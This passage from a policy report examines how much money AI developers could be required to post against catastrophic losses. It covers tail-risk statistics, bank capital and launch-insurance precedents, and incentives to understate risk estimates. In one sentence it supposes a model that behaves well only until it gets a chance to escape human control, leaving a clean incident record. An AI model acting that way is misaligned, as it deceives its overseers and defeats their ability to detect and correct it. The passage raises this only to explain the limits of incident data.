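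An analyst then combines the scenarios, usually by simulation. A computer generates many thousands of simulated years, in which each scenario occurs or not according to its probability, and records each year's total loss. The resulting loss distribution gives the probability of losing more than any given amount in a year.

There is more than one way to reduce a loss distribution to a single number. The earlier illustration has only one scenario, the $100bn disaster, and the developer's precaution would cut its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The table also shows what would happen if the chance fell to 0.09%.

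| Measure | Definition | 1% chance | 0.5% chance | 0.09% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average loss over all years | $1bn | $0.5bn | $0.09bn |
| Value at risk at 99.9% | Smallest amount that losses exceed in no more than 1 year in 1,000 | $100bn | $100bn | $0 |
| Expected shortfall at 99.9% | Average loss in the worst 0.1% of years | $100bn | $100bn | $90bn |

If the required amount equals value at risk, the developer gets no reduction for taking the precaution, because the disaster is still more likely than 1 in 1,000. If the probability fell just below that threshold, the requirement would drop to zero. Expected shortfall avoids the sudden drop but doesn't reward the precaution either. Expected loss does reward it, but the resulting $0.5bn fund would cover only half a percent of the victims' losses. One option is to set the amount of cover by value at risk and let its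 price follow expected loss, as a well-informed insurer's premium would. The requirement would also change more smoothly if the distribution included many scenarios of different sizes.

### How much depends on the largest losses

A second illustration replaces the single disaster with a range of them. Suppose the yearly chance of a loss above $1bn is *p*, and larger losses thin out as a power law with exponent *a*. For any loss *x* of at least $1bn,

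*P(loss > x) = p · (x / $1bn)^(−a)*

With *a* = 2, losses ten times larger are 100 times rarer. With *a* = 1 they are ten times rarer, and with *a* = 0.5 only about three times rarer. To find the loss that the developer would exceed once in 1,000 years, set the probability to 0.001 and solve for *x*:

*required amount = $1bn · (p / 0.001)^(1/a)*

The formula works as long as *p* is at least 0.1%.

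| Exponent *a* | Required amount at *p* = 1% | Required amount at *p* = 10% | Expected shortfall at *p* = 1%, counting any loss above $100tn as $100tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.2bn | $10bn | $6.3bn |
| 1 | $10bn | $100bn | $102bn |
| 0.5 | $100bn | $10tn | $6.2tn |

Raising *p* from 1% to 10% multiplies the required amount by about 3, 10 or 100, depending on *a*. So the sum is most sensitive to the developer's estimate when very large disasters are relatively likely. The choice of confidence level matters just as much, because the formula uses only the ratio of *p* to the chosen rarity. Requiring cover against the 1-in-10,000-year loss therefore has the same effect as a tenfold rise in *p*.

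When *a* is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. If an analyst simulated more and more years, the average loss would keep climbing, because eventually one year's loss would outweigh all the earlier ones. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the ordinary example of dividing 1 by a number picked at random between 0 and 1. The result exceeds 10 a tenth of the time and 1,000 a thousandth of the time, which is a power law with *a* = 1.

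Real losses have a ceiling because the world contains a finite amount to lose, and this makes the expected loss finite. But the expected loss then depends on where the analyst puts the ceiling. With *a* = 0.5 and *p* = 1%, it is about $2bn a year if the ceiling is $10tn and $6.3bn if it is $100tn. One reason to use value at risk is that it avoids this problem, but it does so only because it leaves out how bad the losses beyond the cut-off are.

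### Banks and their rarest losses

Banks have already tried to set funding requirements this way. They suffer operational losses from causes such as fraud, failed systems and lawsuits. Most of these losses are small, but a few are enormous. The Basel II rules of 2004 introduced the Advanced Measurement Approach, which let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital it needed against such losses.

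Rachev, Chernobai and Menn describe the standard calculation. A bank divided its activities into eight business lines and its losses into seven types, such as external fraud, which made 56 combinations. For each combination, it estimated a distribution of yearly losses and took the value at risk at a high confidence level, such as 99.9%. The capital charge was the sum of these 56 values.

A bank with ten years of records had only about a 1% chance of having seen a 1-in-1,000-year loss in any one combination, so it had to fit a curve to smaller losses and extend it far beyond them. Testing the curve by comparing its past predictions with actual losses, known as backtesting, would have taken centuries.

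*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined what happens if the loss curve has an infinite mean, as some published analyses of bank losses suggested. A single combination with an infinite mean gives the whole bank an infinite mean, however well the other 55 risks are understood. The paper called this the "one loss causes ruin" problem.

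Heavy tails can also reverse the usual benefit of diversification, so that adding up separate values at risk gives too small a sum. Adding is normally cautious because two independent risks rarely have their worst year together. The power-law illustration can be extended to two such risks, each with *p* = 1%. With *a* = 2, each needs $3.2bn, or $6.3bn in total, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss on the pair is only about $4.5bn. With *a* = 0.5, each needs $100bn, or $200bn in total, but the loss on the pair is about $400bn. The combined loss then nearly always comes from a single huge event, and a second risk doubles the chance of one, which at *a* = 0.5 raises the sum needed to four times that for one risk. A regulator that added separate sums for AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-enabled pandemics could therefore end up with too little.

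The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed to end the use of banks' own models to set capital for operational risk. The Committee had reviewed banks' modelling practices and found them inherently complex and too varied for the results to be compared. It concluded that this had made risk-weighted assets more variable and eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios.

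These complaints were about complexity and comparability, but the statistics help explain them. When the data contain little information about the tail, two competent teams can fit different curves to similar records. If one estimates *a* = 0.8 and the other 0.6, they arrive at $18bn and $46bn at *p* = 1%, and a supervisor has no good way to tell which is right.

Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, blames regulators as well as banks for the failures that undermined the approach. According to Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks planned to reuse their models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules under which supervisors consider each bank's particular risks.

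Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* explains that the replacement combines a measure of a bank's size, taken from its financial statements, with the bank's history of operational losses. The change took years to reach some countries. South African banks had to comply by July 2025, according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025).

The Basel Committee (2016) said its proposal balanced simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested the formula on hypothetical and realistic banks and concluded that it sacrificed too much for simplicity. The required capital didn't respond properly when a bank's risk changed, and it didn't distinguish well between banks with different risks. An AI version would probably do worse, because developers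 have no long record of catastrophic losses to put into the half of the formula that uses past losses, so the required sum would depend only on the developer's size.

### Insurance for rocket launches

US space law comes closer to what an AI rule would need, because it sets a sum for rare, violent accidents that have little history. Before a licensed launch, the company must show that it could pay for the "maximum probable loss", normally by buying insurance. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, defines this as the greatest loss that one can reasonably expect from the launch. It counts a loss as reasonably expected if the probability is at least 1 in 10 million for harm to the public, or 1 in 100,000 for harm to government property and personnel.

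The company supplies data on its rocket and trajectory, and the FAA does the calculation, normally within 90 days. The company never has to buy more than $500m of cover for the public or $100m for government property, or more than the world market offers at a reasonable cost. It can also use other methods, such as escrow, if they meet the same conditions. The federal government may pay claims above the required amount, up to a limit, if Congress provides the money.

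The FAA's method follows the five steps almost exactly. Its software simulates thousands of accidents, covering each way the rocket could fail and each moment when it could fail. For each accident, the software predicts where the debris would land and how many people it would kill or seriously injure. The agency adds up the probabilities to get a curve showing the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on, then reads off the number of casualties at the 1-in-10-million level.

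Then it converts casualties into dollars. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the usual sum as $3m per casualty, plus 25% of that total for property damage. If the curve showed 12 casualties at the cut-off, the company would need $36m plus $9m, or $45m. In 2016 the five active licences required between $10m and $99m, with an average of about $51m.

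GAO has criticised almost every part of this calculation. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) found that the FAA had used the same method since 1988, and insurers and risk modellers called it outdated. The FAA then based its estimate on a single accident scenario, whereas insurers would simulate tens of thousands. By 2016, the FAA had adopted such simulations.

The FAA did not update the $3m figure. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) found that the figure, fixed since 1988, was probably too low, and that the FAA's other changes had tended to reduce the amount of insurance required. A study for the FAA had suggested roughly doubling the figure, which would raise the $45m in the example to about $90m. In January 2025 officials were still deciding whether to change the figure.

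The 2018 audit also criticised the FAA for keeping its probability thresholds from the 1990s without checking whether they still made sense under the new method. The thresholds split the risk between the company and the taxpayer, so GAO concluded that the FAA couldn't know whether it was requiring too much insurance or too little.

*Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), from the FAA's industry-based Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, explains how the FAA chose the public threshold. In 1996 the FAA reasoned that a launch from a federal site should have no more than about a 1-in-a-million chance of hurting a member of the public. A cut-off of 1 in a million would have made the maximum probable loss zero, and no company would have needed insurance. The FAA thought Congress wanted a meaningful amount of insurance, so it chose 1 in 10 million.

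The committee favors a threshold of 1 in a million. It notes that the FAA now thinks this would seldom reduce the requirement to zero, and that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 have injured nobody among the uninvolved public. The safety record is weak support for the change. Even if each launch had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury, 1,000 launches would pass without one more than a third of the time, so the record can't help anyone choose between thresholds of 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

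By choosing a probability threshold, the FAA decided how much insurance launch companies should buy. Legislators setting a threshold for AI would face the same choice, with far more at stake. At *p* = 1% and *a* = 1, a yearly threshold of 1 in 10 million would require $100tn. Even a yearly threshold of 1 in 1,000 would require $10bn, which is 20 times the launch programme's cap. Whether developers could find such sums is a separate problem.

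### What AI assessments could supply

The launch calculation works because engineers know how rockets break up and where the pieces fall. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported that AI has no comparable method. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is. Analysts can usually list the ways a nuclear power or aerospace system might fail, but they have no such list for a general-purpose model that operates in an open-ended environment.

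Developers' published frameworks don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover what developers commit to on paper, so a developer could have better numbers internally, but it would still have to produce them in a form a regulator could use.

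The most developed attempt to produce dollar figures is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI. They tested their method mainly on cyberattacks. It starts with a baseline in which attackers don't use AI. In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $50m of damage. That makes 20 successes and $1bn of damage a year. Experts then estimate how each number would change if the attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. If attempts rose to eight per group and the success rate to 3%, there would be 48 successes and $2.4bn of damage a year, so AI would have added $1.4bn.

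In the real method, experts give each number as a range. They estimate separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. A simulation draws from the ranges thousands of times and produces statements of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". Each statement gives a point on a loss distribution, which is needed to set the required sum.

To check the process, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities that they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but slight evidence, because the test involved one person and three errors, all in baseline estimates, where historical data exist. Nobody yet has enough data on AI-caused harm to test the final figures.

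The method is also better suited to estimating ordinary losses than the rare ones that would determine the required amount. The team combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios. They kept those that were plausible and, where records existed, had been common, then added a few novel ones. This is sensible for estimating typical yearly damage, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss could easily come from a scenario they dropped.

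The required sum can also change greatly if steps in the risk assessment depend on one another. Suppose a catastrophe requires an attacker to get through three stages, each with a 10% chance of success. If the stages are independent, the overall chance is 0.1%. If the same ability gets the attacker through all three, it is 10%. In the power-law illustration with *a* = 1, the required sum would be $1bn in the first case and $100bn in the second. Murray and colleagues try to avoid steps that depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with Bayesian networks, which represent such dependencies directly but become hard to compute as they grow and require many probabilities that experts struggle to estimate.

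Experts will also disagree, and the rule for combining their answers can change the required sum several-fold. If three experts put *p* at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, using the median (1%) gives $10bn at *a* = 1, while using the mean (3.7%) gives $37bn.

Finally, someone has to decide which developer is responsible for the added $1.4bn. If two developers offer equally capable models, each can argue that its own adds no risk because attackers would otherwise have used the other's. Neither would then post funds for the harm their models cause together. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. A better funding rule would measure each model's risk against a world without such models, then divide the total among developers, perhaps by usage.

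### Capability tiers, training compute or modelled loss

A regulator that distrusts these estimates could base the required amount on something easier to observe.

| Basis | How the amount would be set | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A rate per unit of computing used to train the model | Easy to measure and hard to dispute | Ignores safeguards and how people use the model |
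| Capability tier | A fixed sum for each tier | Uses tests that developers already run | Treats very different risks in a tier alike, and jumps at the boundary |
| Modelled loss | Value at risk from a loss distribution | Can reflect safeguards, usage and severity | Depends on tail estimates that nobody can yet check |

Compute would serve the same purpose as financial size in the banks' new formula, and Mignola and colleagues' objection would apply more strongly. A developer that spent heavily on safeguards would owe as much as one that used the same compute and spent nothing on them. Compute also becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve, because developers can get the same abilities with less of it. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers the rule covers than how much each should post.

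Capability tiers track risk more closely, but a regulator would still need a way to set the sum for each tier. It could run a loss model once per tier, using its own experts, and publish the resulting schedule. The figures would be recognized as rough. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Anna Wisakanto and colleagues that already sorts AI risks into broad bands spanning orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities aren't available. If neighbouring bands differ tenfold in *p*, and the regulator assumes *a* = 1, each step up would multiply the required amount by ten. A developer could move down a band by showing that its safeguards work, which a compute-based rule wouldn't allow.

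Full modelled loss would make sense first for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to provide some data. For pandemics and loss of control, the regulator should fix the exponent and the confidence level, so that developers couldn't reach different sums by fitting different curves. The developer's assessment would then affect the amount only through *p*, but it could still change the amount a great deal. At *a* = 1, a developer that believed *p* was 10% and reported 1% would post $10bn instead of $100bn.

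## Does attaching a cost to a developer's own risk estimate make it more honest?

Attaching a cost to a developer's risk estimate can make the estimate more or less accurate, depending on what the developer pays for. A developer that pays when its model does harm has a reason to find out how likely the harm is, but one that pays more for reporting a higher risk has a reason to report a lower one. Requiring a loss-absorbing fund scaled to the developer's own estimate creates both incentives.

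Such a charge can lead a developer to buy a precaution it would otherwise decline. Suppose a rule requires $10bn when the yearly chance of a disaster, *p*, is 1%, and the amount changes in proportion to *p*, as in the power-law formula with *a* = 1. Suppose also that holding the money costs the developer 8% of the amount each year, because it could earn that much more by investing in its business. At a 1% risk, this cost is $0.8bn a year. The $0.3bn precaution from the earlier illustration halves the risk, so it would now save $0.4bn a year in holding costs. The developer that declined the precaution when only its $20bn of assets were at stake would now buy it. Bankruptcy doesn't protect the developer from the holding cost, which it pays every year whether or not a disaster happens.

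A risk estimate worth $0.8bn a year would also get more scrutiny than one in a system card. The regulator would have a reason to challenge it, and an insurer or lender that shared the loss would compare it with its own estimate. The developer also knows more about its risks than any of them. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, made the same point about banks in the 1990s, arguing that a capital rule based on a bank's own model uses the bank's better methods for measuring risk.

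All of this assumes that the reported figure is true. The developer could save the same $0.4bn by reporting 0.5% and leaving the model as it is. Buying the precaution makes it $0.2bn a year better off, counting the $0.1bn it saves on expected losses of its own assets, while understating the risk makes it $0.4bn a year better off. Finance staff would also have a reason to question a high figure but little reason to question a low one.

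### Paying for harm and paying for the report

A developer that stands to lose its own money has a reason to learn its true risk, because it can then choose its precautions better. Suppose a developer has $100bn of its own money at stake and thinks its yearly chance of a $100bn disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. A precaution costing $0.3bn a year would halve that chance, cutting the expected loss by $0.95bn a year if the risk is high and $0.05bn if it is low. The average is $0.5bn, so the developer buys the precaution. If a test showed that the risk was low, the developer could skip the precaution and be $0.25bn a year better off. Since there is a 50% chance of that result, the test is worth up to $125m a year to the developer, which therefore wants it to be accurate.

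If the developer can lose only $20bn, the precaution saves it at most $0.19bn, so it never buys the precaution. No test result could change that decision, so the test is worth nothing to the developer. Being judgment-proof therefore weakens a developer's incentive to learn about a risk as well as to reduce it.

If a developer's owners put new money into the posted fund, the developer has more to lose in a disaster, but the amount rises with the risk it reports. Reporting 1% adds $10bn to its possible loss and reporting 0.5% adds only $5bn, so the more candid developer loses more. To reward candour, a rule would have to take more money after a disaster from a developer that had reported a low risk.

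### When banks name their own maximum loss

Bank regulators considered a rule of that kind in the 1990s, when deciding how much capital banks should hold against losses on the securities they trade. The Federal Reserve credited the theory to two of its own economists (Federal Register, 1995), and *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) later set it out fully. A bank names the largest trading loss it expects over a fixed period, and this becomes its capital requirement for trading. If it loses more, it pays a penalty. A low figure reduces the capital the bank must hold but makes a penalty more likely.

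A simplified version shows why this could work. Let *L* be the loss and *C* the amount the bank commits. Capital costs the bank *c* per dollar over the period, and the penalty is *k* dollars for each dollar of loss above *C*. The bank chooses *C* to minimise

*c · C + k · (average loss above C)*

One more dollar of commitment costs *c*, and it saves *k* whenever the loss turns out to be larger than *C*. The bank therefore raises its commitment until

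*P(L > C) = c / k*

At 8% a year, capital costs 2 cents per dollar over three months. If the penalty is $2 for each dollar of excess loss, the bank commits to a loss that it thinks it has a 1% chance of exceeding. The regulator can set the confidence level by adjusting the penalty, without inspecting the bank's model. The bank can also use knowledge that isn't in any formal model, such as its managers' judgment and their plans for cutting losses quickly.

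Kupiec and O'Brien calculated the effect of penalties on 12 hypothetical banks whose deposits the government insured at a flat premium. The insurer bore any losses too large for the shareholders, a subsidy worth 69 units in total. The subsidy fell to about 21 units with a penalty of $1 per dollar of excess loss, about 11 with a $2 penalty, and about 10 with a $3 penalty. Most of the banks responded to the penalty, but a minority kept a large subsidy, and Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that such banks would need more direct regulation.

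The banks that didn't respond were judgment-proof. In the paper's simplest case, banks can raise money freely and buy securities as risky as they like. A bank with no profitable loans to protect then either avoids all risk of failure or gambles everything. If the gamble fails, the bank's owners lose the business whether or not they also owe a fine, so the fine can't deter them.

Later analyses were less favourable. Prescott (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, treated the scheme as a menu from which each bank picks a level of capital and matching fines. Prescott worked out the best fines for such a menu and found that the proposed ones were inefficient and might have to be high. Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, concluded that the approach works only for banks with unlimited capital, which don't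 need it because they can't fail.

An AI rule would need far higher penalties because the losses are much rarer. If holding funds costs 8% a year, making a developer commit enough to cover its 1-in-1,000-year loss would require a penalty of 0.08 / 0.001, or $80 for every dollar of loss above the amount committed. A disaster that exceeded that amount by $10bn would bring an $800bn fine.

### The fine that would make honesty pay

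The same reasoning applies to a developer that reports a probability. Call the reported chance *r*, the true chance *p*, and the fine after a disaster *F(r)*. Under the $10bn rule, the required amount is $1,000bn times *r*, so the yearly holding cost is $80bn times *r*. On average, the developer pays each year

*$80bn · r + p · F(r)*

The regulator wants this total to be lowest when the developer reports the truth. At the lowest point, a slightly lower report would save exactly as much in holding costs as it added in expected fines, which means that

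*$80bn + p · F′(r) = 0*

For this to hold at *r = p*, whatever *p* is, the slope of the fine must be −$80bn / *r*. If a developer that reports the highest permitted chance, *R*, pays no fine, then

*F(r) = $80bn · ln(R / r)*

The table shows the result when the highest permitted report is 10% and the true chance is 1%.

| Reported chance | Required amount | Yearly holding cost | Fine if a disaster happens | Average yearly cost, including fines |
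|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100bn | $8bn | $0 | $8bn |
| 1% | $10bn | $0.8bn | $184.2bn | $2.64bn |
| 0.5% | $5bn | $0.4bn | $239.7bn | $2.80bn |
| 0.1% | $1bn | $0.08bn | $368.4bn | $3.76bn |

An honest report costs a developer the least, but only because the fines for understating risk are enormous. After a disaster, a developer that reported a 0.5% risk must pay about $55bn more than one that reported 1%. If those were the only two reports allowed, a $40bn difference would be enough, because a 1% chance of paying $40bn cancels the $0.4bn saved by reporting 0.5% instead of 1%. The other $15bn is needed to deter every smaller understatement as well, including those by developers whose true risk is below 1%.

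An honest developer would still owe a fine of $184.2bn after a disaster. Lowering the highest permitted report to 1% would remove that fine, but the $55bn gap would remain, and a developer with a risk above 1% could no longer report it. The regulator also could not fine only the developers that lied, because a single disaster is weak evidence of who lied. A disaster is twice as likely at a risk of 1% as at 0.5%, so a regulator that had thought the two figures equally plausible would afterwards be only two-thirds sure that the higher one was right.

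The developer in the illustration has $20bn and would also owe damages to victims. It couldn't pay a fine of either $184bn or $240bn, so it has no reason to avoid the larger one. The fine was supposed to correct a judgment-proof developer's self-assessment, but such a developer can't pay it. A regulator could demand the money in advance, but the developer would then have to post another $184bn of collateral on top of a $10bn requirement.

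### Floors and flatter requirements

Suppose, generously, that a regulator could always collect a fine of $20bn on top of any damages, and that the highest permitted report is 1%. The formula reaches $20bn at a report of about 0.78%. Below that figure the fine can't rise further, so a developer that intended to lie would report zero and post nothing. The regulator could prevent this by refusing any report below 0.78%, which would make the required amount at least $7.8bn.

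Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, reached a similar conclusion about banks. If supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks, they may need a minimum capital requirement that ignores reported risk. The requirement gives shareholders more to lose, which makes taking risks with other people's money less attractive. It also leaves the bank with more money to pay a penalty. The second benefit applies to AI only if the developer still has the money after a disaster and victims don't have first claim on it.

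*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) examines banks that choose among risk models, each of which forecasts both small and large losses. If the models make clearly different predictions about ordinary losses, a regulator can get truthful reports by penalising a bank whenever its losses would have been unlikely under the model it chose. Penalties fail when the models differ only in their predictions about extreme losses, because the regulator then learns that a model was too optimistic only from losses so large that the bank has already defaulted.

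Colliard found three ways to get banks to report their risk honestly. The government could rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and let the others fail. It could require so much capital that even a bank that understated its risk would survive long enough to pay a penalty. Or it could let banks that reported high risk keep more of their profits. The rescue would be particularly hard to copy for AI. It would have to benefit the developer's owners to reward candour, and few governments would save a company after a catastrophe because it had warned that one was likely. Refusing to compensate the victims of a less candid developer would punish the victims rather than the developer.

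Colliard also disputed the case for a floor. Blum's argument depends on a model with only two types of bank and two levels of loss. In a richer model, it is usually better to make the requirement less sensitive to the reported figure across its whole range. A floor can even strengthen riskier banks' incentive to understate their risk. It restricts lending by the safest banks, which raises interest rates, so riskier banks gain more from the extra lending that understatement allows.

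Making the required amount less sensitive to a developer's risk estimate removes the reason to lie, but it also removes most of the reason to make the model safer. If the largest collectible fine is $20bn, it can deter a developer from falsely halving its estimate only if doing so lowers the required amount by no more than about $1.8bn, from $10bn at 1% to $8.2bn at 0.5%. A developer that really halved its risk would then save only $0.14bn a year in holding costs and $0.1bn on its own assets, which is less than the $0.3bn the precaution costs.

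In the published version, Colliard (2019) adds audits, which supervisors can use to discourage optimistic models. Supervisors need to audit less when the requirement is less sensitive to the models' estimates. For AI, it is unclear whether an auditor could tell that a developer's risk estimate was too low before a disaster happened.

### Checking a forecast against 250 trading days

Bank supervisors can often check a bank's estimates of market risk against its actual losses, because banks record gains and losses every trading day. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* requires a bank that uses its own model to estimate, for each trading day, the loss it should exceed only 1% of the time. The bank then counts how many times its losses exceeded the estimate over the past 250 trading days, or about a year. If the model is accurate, that should happen two or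 three times.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier on the bank's modelled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the amber zone, the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement. In the red zone, the bank needs about a third more capital for the same modelled risk, or the supervisor may stop it from using the model. If the bank can't produce a profit figure or a risk estimate for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank doesn't gain by failing to measure.

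The multiplier corrects an understatement more than it punishes it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* says that the increase should roughly restore the intended level of safety. Five exceptions suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a bell curve, the bank needs about 13% more capital to make up the difference, which is the amount the first amber step adds. Repetition makes the threat stronger. Colliard cites a numerical study by Cuoco and Liu, which found that the prospect of higher requirements in later periods strongly disciplined banks.

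Even with 250 observations, the test can easily misclassify a model. According to the Committee's guidance, an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions. A model that covers only 98% of days, so that large losses are twice as common as the bank claims, has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. At 97% coverage the chance falls to 12.8%, and at 95% to 0.5%. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off would pass most accurate models and fail most inaccurate ones.

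For a disaster expected once in a century, each observation takes a year instead of a day. The probabilities are the same, so a developer that reported a 1% annual risk when the true risk was 2% would still have a 43.9% chance of looking accurate after 250 years. A more realistic ten-year trial could barely distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk, because the chance of no disaster would be 90% at 1% and 95% at 0.5%. Combining the records of ten developers would shorten the 250-year test to 25 years, but by then the developers would have replaced their models many times, and most of the records would describe systems no longer in use.

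This is also why the Basel Committee could drop banks' own models for operational losses while keeping them for trading. Credit risk is somewhere in between. Colliard notes that credit risk models are extremely difficult to backtest because they usually forecast a year ahead and the data are scarce.

### Near misses and smaller incidents

Supporters of a risk-scaled requirement can reply that regulators don't have to wait for a catastrophe to check a developer's estimate, because they can check it against smaller incidents, which happen more often. In the power-law illustration with *a* = 1, losses above $10m are 100 times as common as losses above $1bn. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $1bn would therefore average about one loss above $10m a year. If it reported 0.5%, regulators would expect about five such losses in ten years, but there would probably be about ten.

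If the regulator fines the developer for each smaller incident instead of for the disaster, the fines also become small enough to collect. Each can be 100 times smaller and have the same average effect, so the extra fine for having said 0.5% instead of 1% falls from $55bn to $0.55bn, which a company with $20bn could pay. For harms such as cyberattacks, where small losses are frequent and have the same causes as large ones, this is probably the best solution to uncollectable fines.

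But the calculation depends on the ratio of small losses to large ones, which depends on *a*. With *a* = 0.5, losses above $10m are only ten times as common as losses above $1bn. Suppose this is the true ratio but the regulator has assumed 100. A developer with a true 1% risk would pay least by reporting 0.1%, and its record of small incidents would appear to confirm that figure. It would post $1bn instead of the $100bn that the formula requires for *a* = 0.5.

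Developers can also suppress incident data more easily than banks can suppress trading losses. A supervisor knows that a trading day took place and can count a missing figure against the bank. A near miss may leave no trace unless the developer looks for it, and a developer that faces a fine of half a billion dollars or more for each near miss has a strong reason not to look. Incident-reporting rules help more with events that outsiders can see, such as an attack on another company, than with an agent that nearly did damage during an internal test.

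Some catastrophes might be preceded by few smaller incidents of the same kind. An engineered pandemic could come from the first serious attempt. A model that behaved well only while it had no chance of escaping human control would have a clean record until that chance came. Incident data could therefore correct a developer's estimate of everyday harm but barely test its estimate of tail risk, which determines most of the required amount.

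Another approach compares experts' answers with one another, so it doesn't have to wait for any incident. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, in return for cover against disasters that no insurer could bear. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, respondents then do best by answering honestly, if they expect enough of the others to do so and have no other interest in the result.

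Trout acknowledges that developers would also have an incentive to understate the risk, because they pay the fee, and suggests either a much larger reward for informative answers or leaving a developer's own answer out of the calculation of its fee. Leaving the answer out would mean that a developer no longer paid more for reporting a higher risk, but also that the party that knows most about a model had no direct influence on the fee.

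### Lower estimates without lying

So far we have assumed that the developer knows its risk and chooses whether to report it. In practice, the developer could lower its estimate without anyone saying something they believed to be false.

The simplest way for a developer to keep its risk estimate low is not to test for dangers. A danger that nobody has tested for usually isn't in the list of scenarios, so it adds nothing to the required amount. Suppose a new set of tests has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a danger that would raise the honest estimate from 1% to 3%. Finding it would add $1.6bn a year to the developer's holding costs, so running the tests adds an average of $0.16bn a year, on top of the price of the tests themselves.

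*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models a related problem, in which companies decide how much to investigate the dangers of their products. If the law makes them disclose what they find, customers learn more from each discovery, but companies investigate less than they would if they could keep quiet about bad results. This effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society. A funding rule would discourage investigation further, because a bad result would also raise the amount the developer must post.

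An earlier version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006), finds the same problem under negligence but not under strict liability. A company that is strictly liable pays for all the harm whether or not it discloses the danger, so it doesn't mind revealing what it knows, and the disclosure rule makes no difference. This result would hold only partly for a judgment-proof developer, which pays for only part of the harm. Insurance can also bring the problem back. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2015), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, point out that information helps a company prevent accidents but can also lead insurers to class it as a worse risk. The social value of the information can therefore be negative.

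A developer that does investigate its risk can still choose the method that gives the lowest figure. Suppose it has five reasonable methods, each unbiased on a logarithmic scale but typically wrong by a factor of three. If the true risk is 1%, the lowest of the five estimates will typically be about 0.28%. The developer could report that figure, describe the method accurately, and post $2.8bn instead of $10bn without breaking a law against false statements.

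Regulators may still be able to detect this across many reports. Colliard points out that honest modelling mistakes shouldn't depend on how much money is at stake, but strategic choices should. If banks switch to more optimistic models when capital requirements tighten, that is evidence that the choice is strategic. A regulator could collect developers' estimates for a year or two before any money depended on them, then see whether the estimates fell when the funding rule took effect. Real safety improvements could also lower the estimates, so the regulator would want older AI models reassessed with the new methods.

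The requirement could do more harm by making internal documents less candid than by leaving the fund short. Safety staff need to be able to write that a model seems more dangerous than the last one, and to estimate roughly by how much. If a regulator could use that estimate to raise the required amount by billions of dollars, lawyers would probably advise staff to avoid numbers, discuss the worst cases in person, and circulate drafts only after the conclusions were settled. The managers who decide whether to release the model would then read the same softened assessment as the regulator. Even a developer that did not intend to deceive anyone could end up knowing less about its own risk than it did before the rule.

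## What have firms done when their own assessments set what they had to hold?

Theory predicts that firms will understate a risk when doing so saves them money. The best test is in banking, where supervisors collect banks' risk estimates and later learn which borrowers defaulted. Coal mining provides a different test, because some US states accepted a mining company's own finances as security for its clean-up costs.

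### Banks that estimated their own risk

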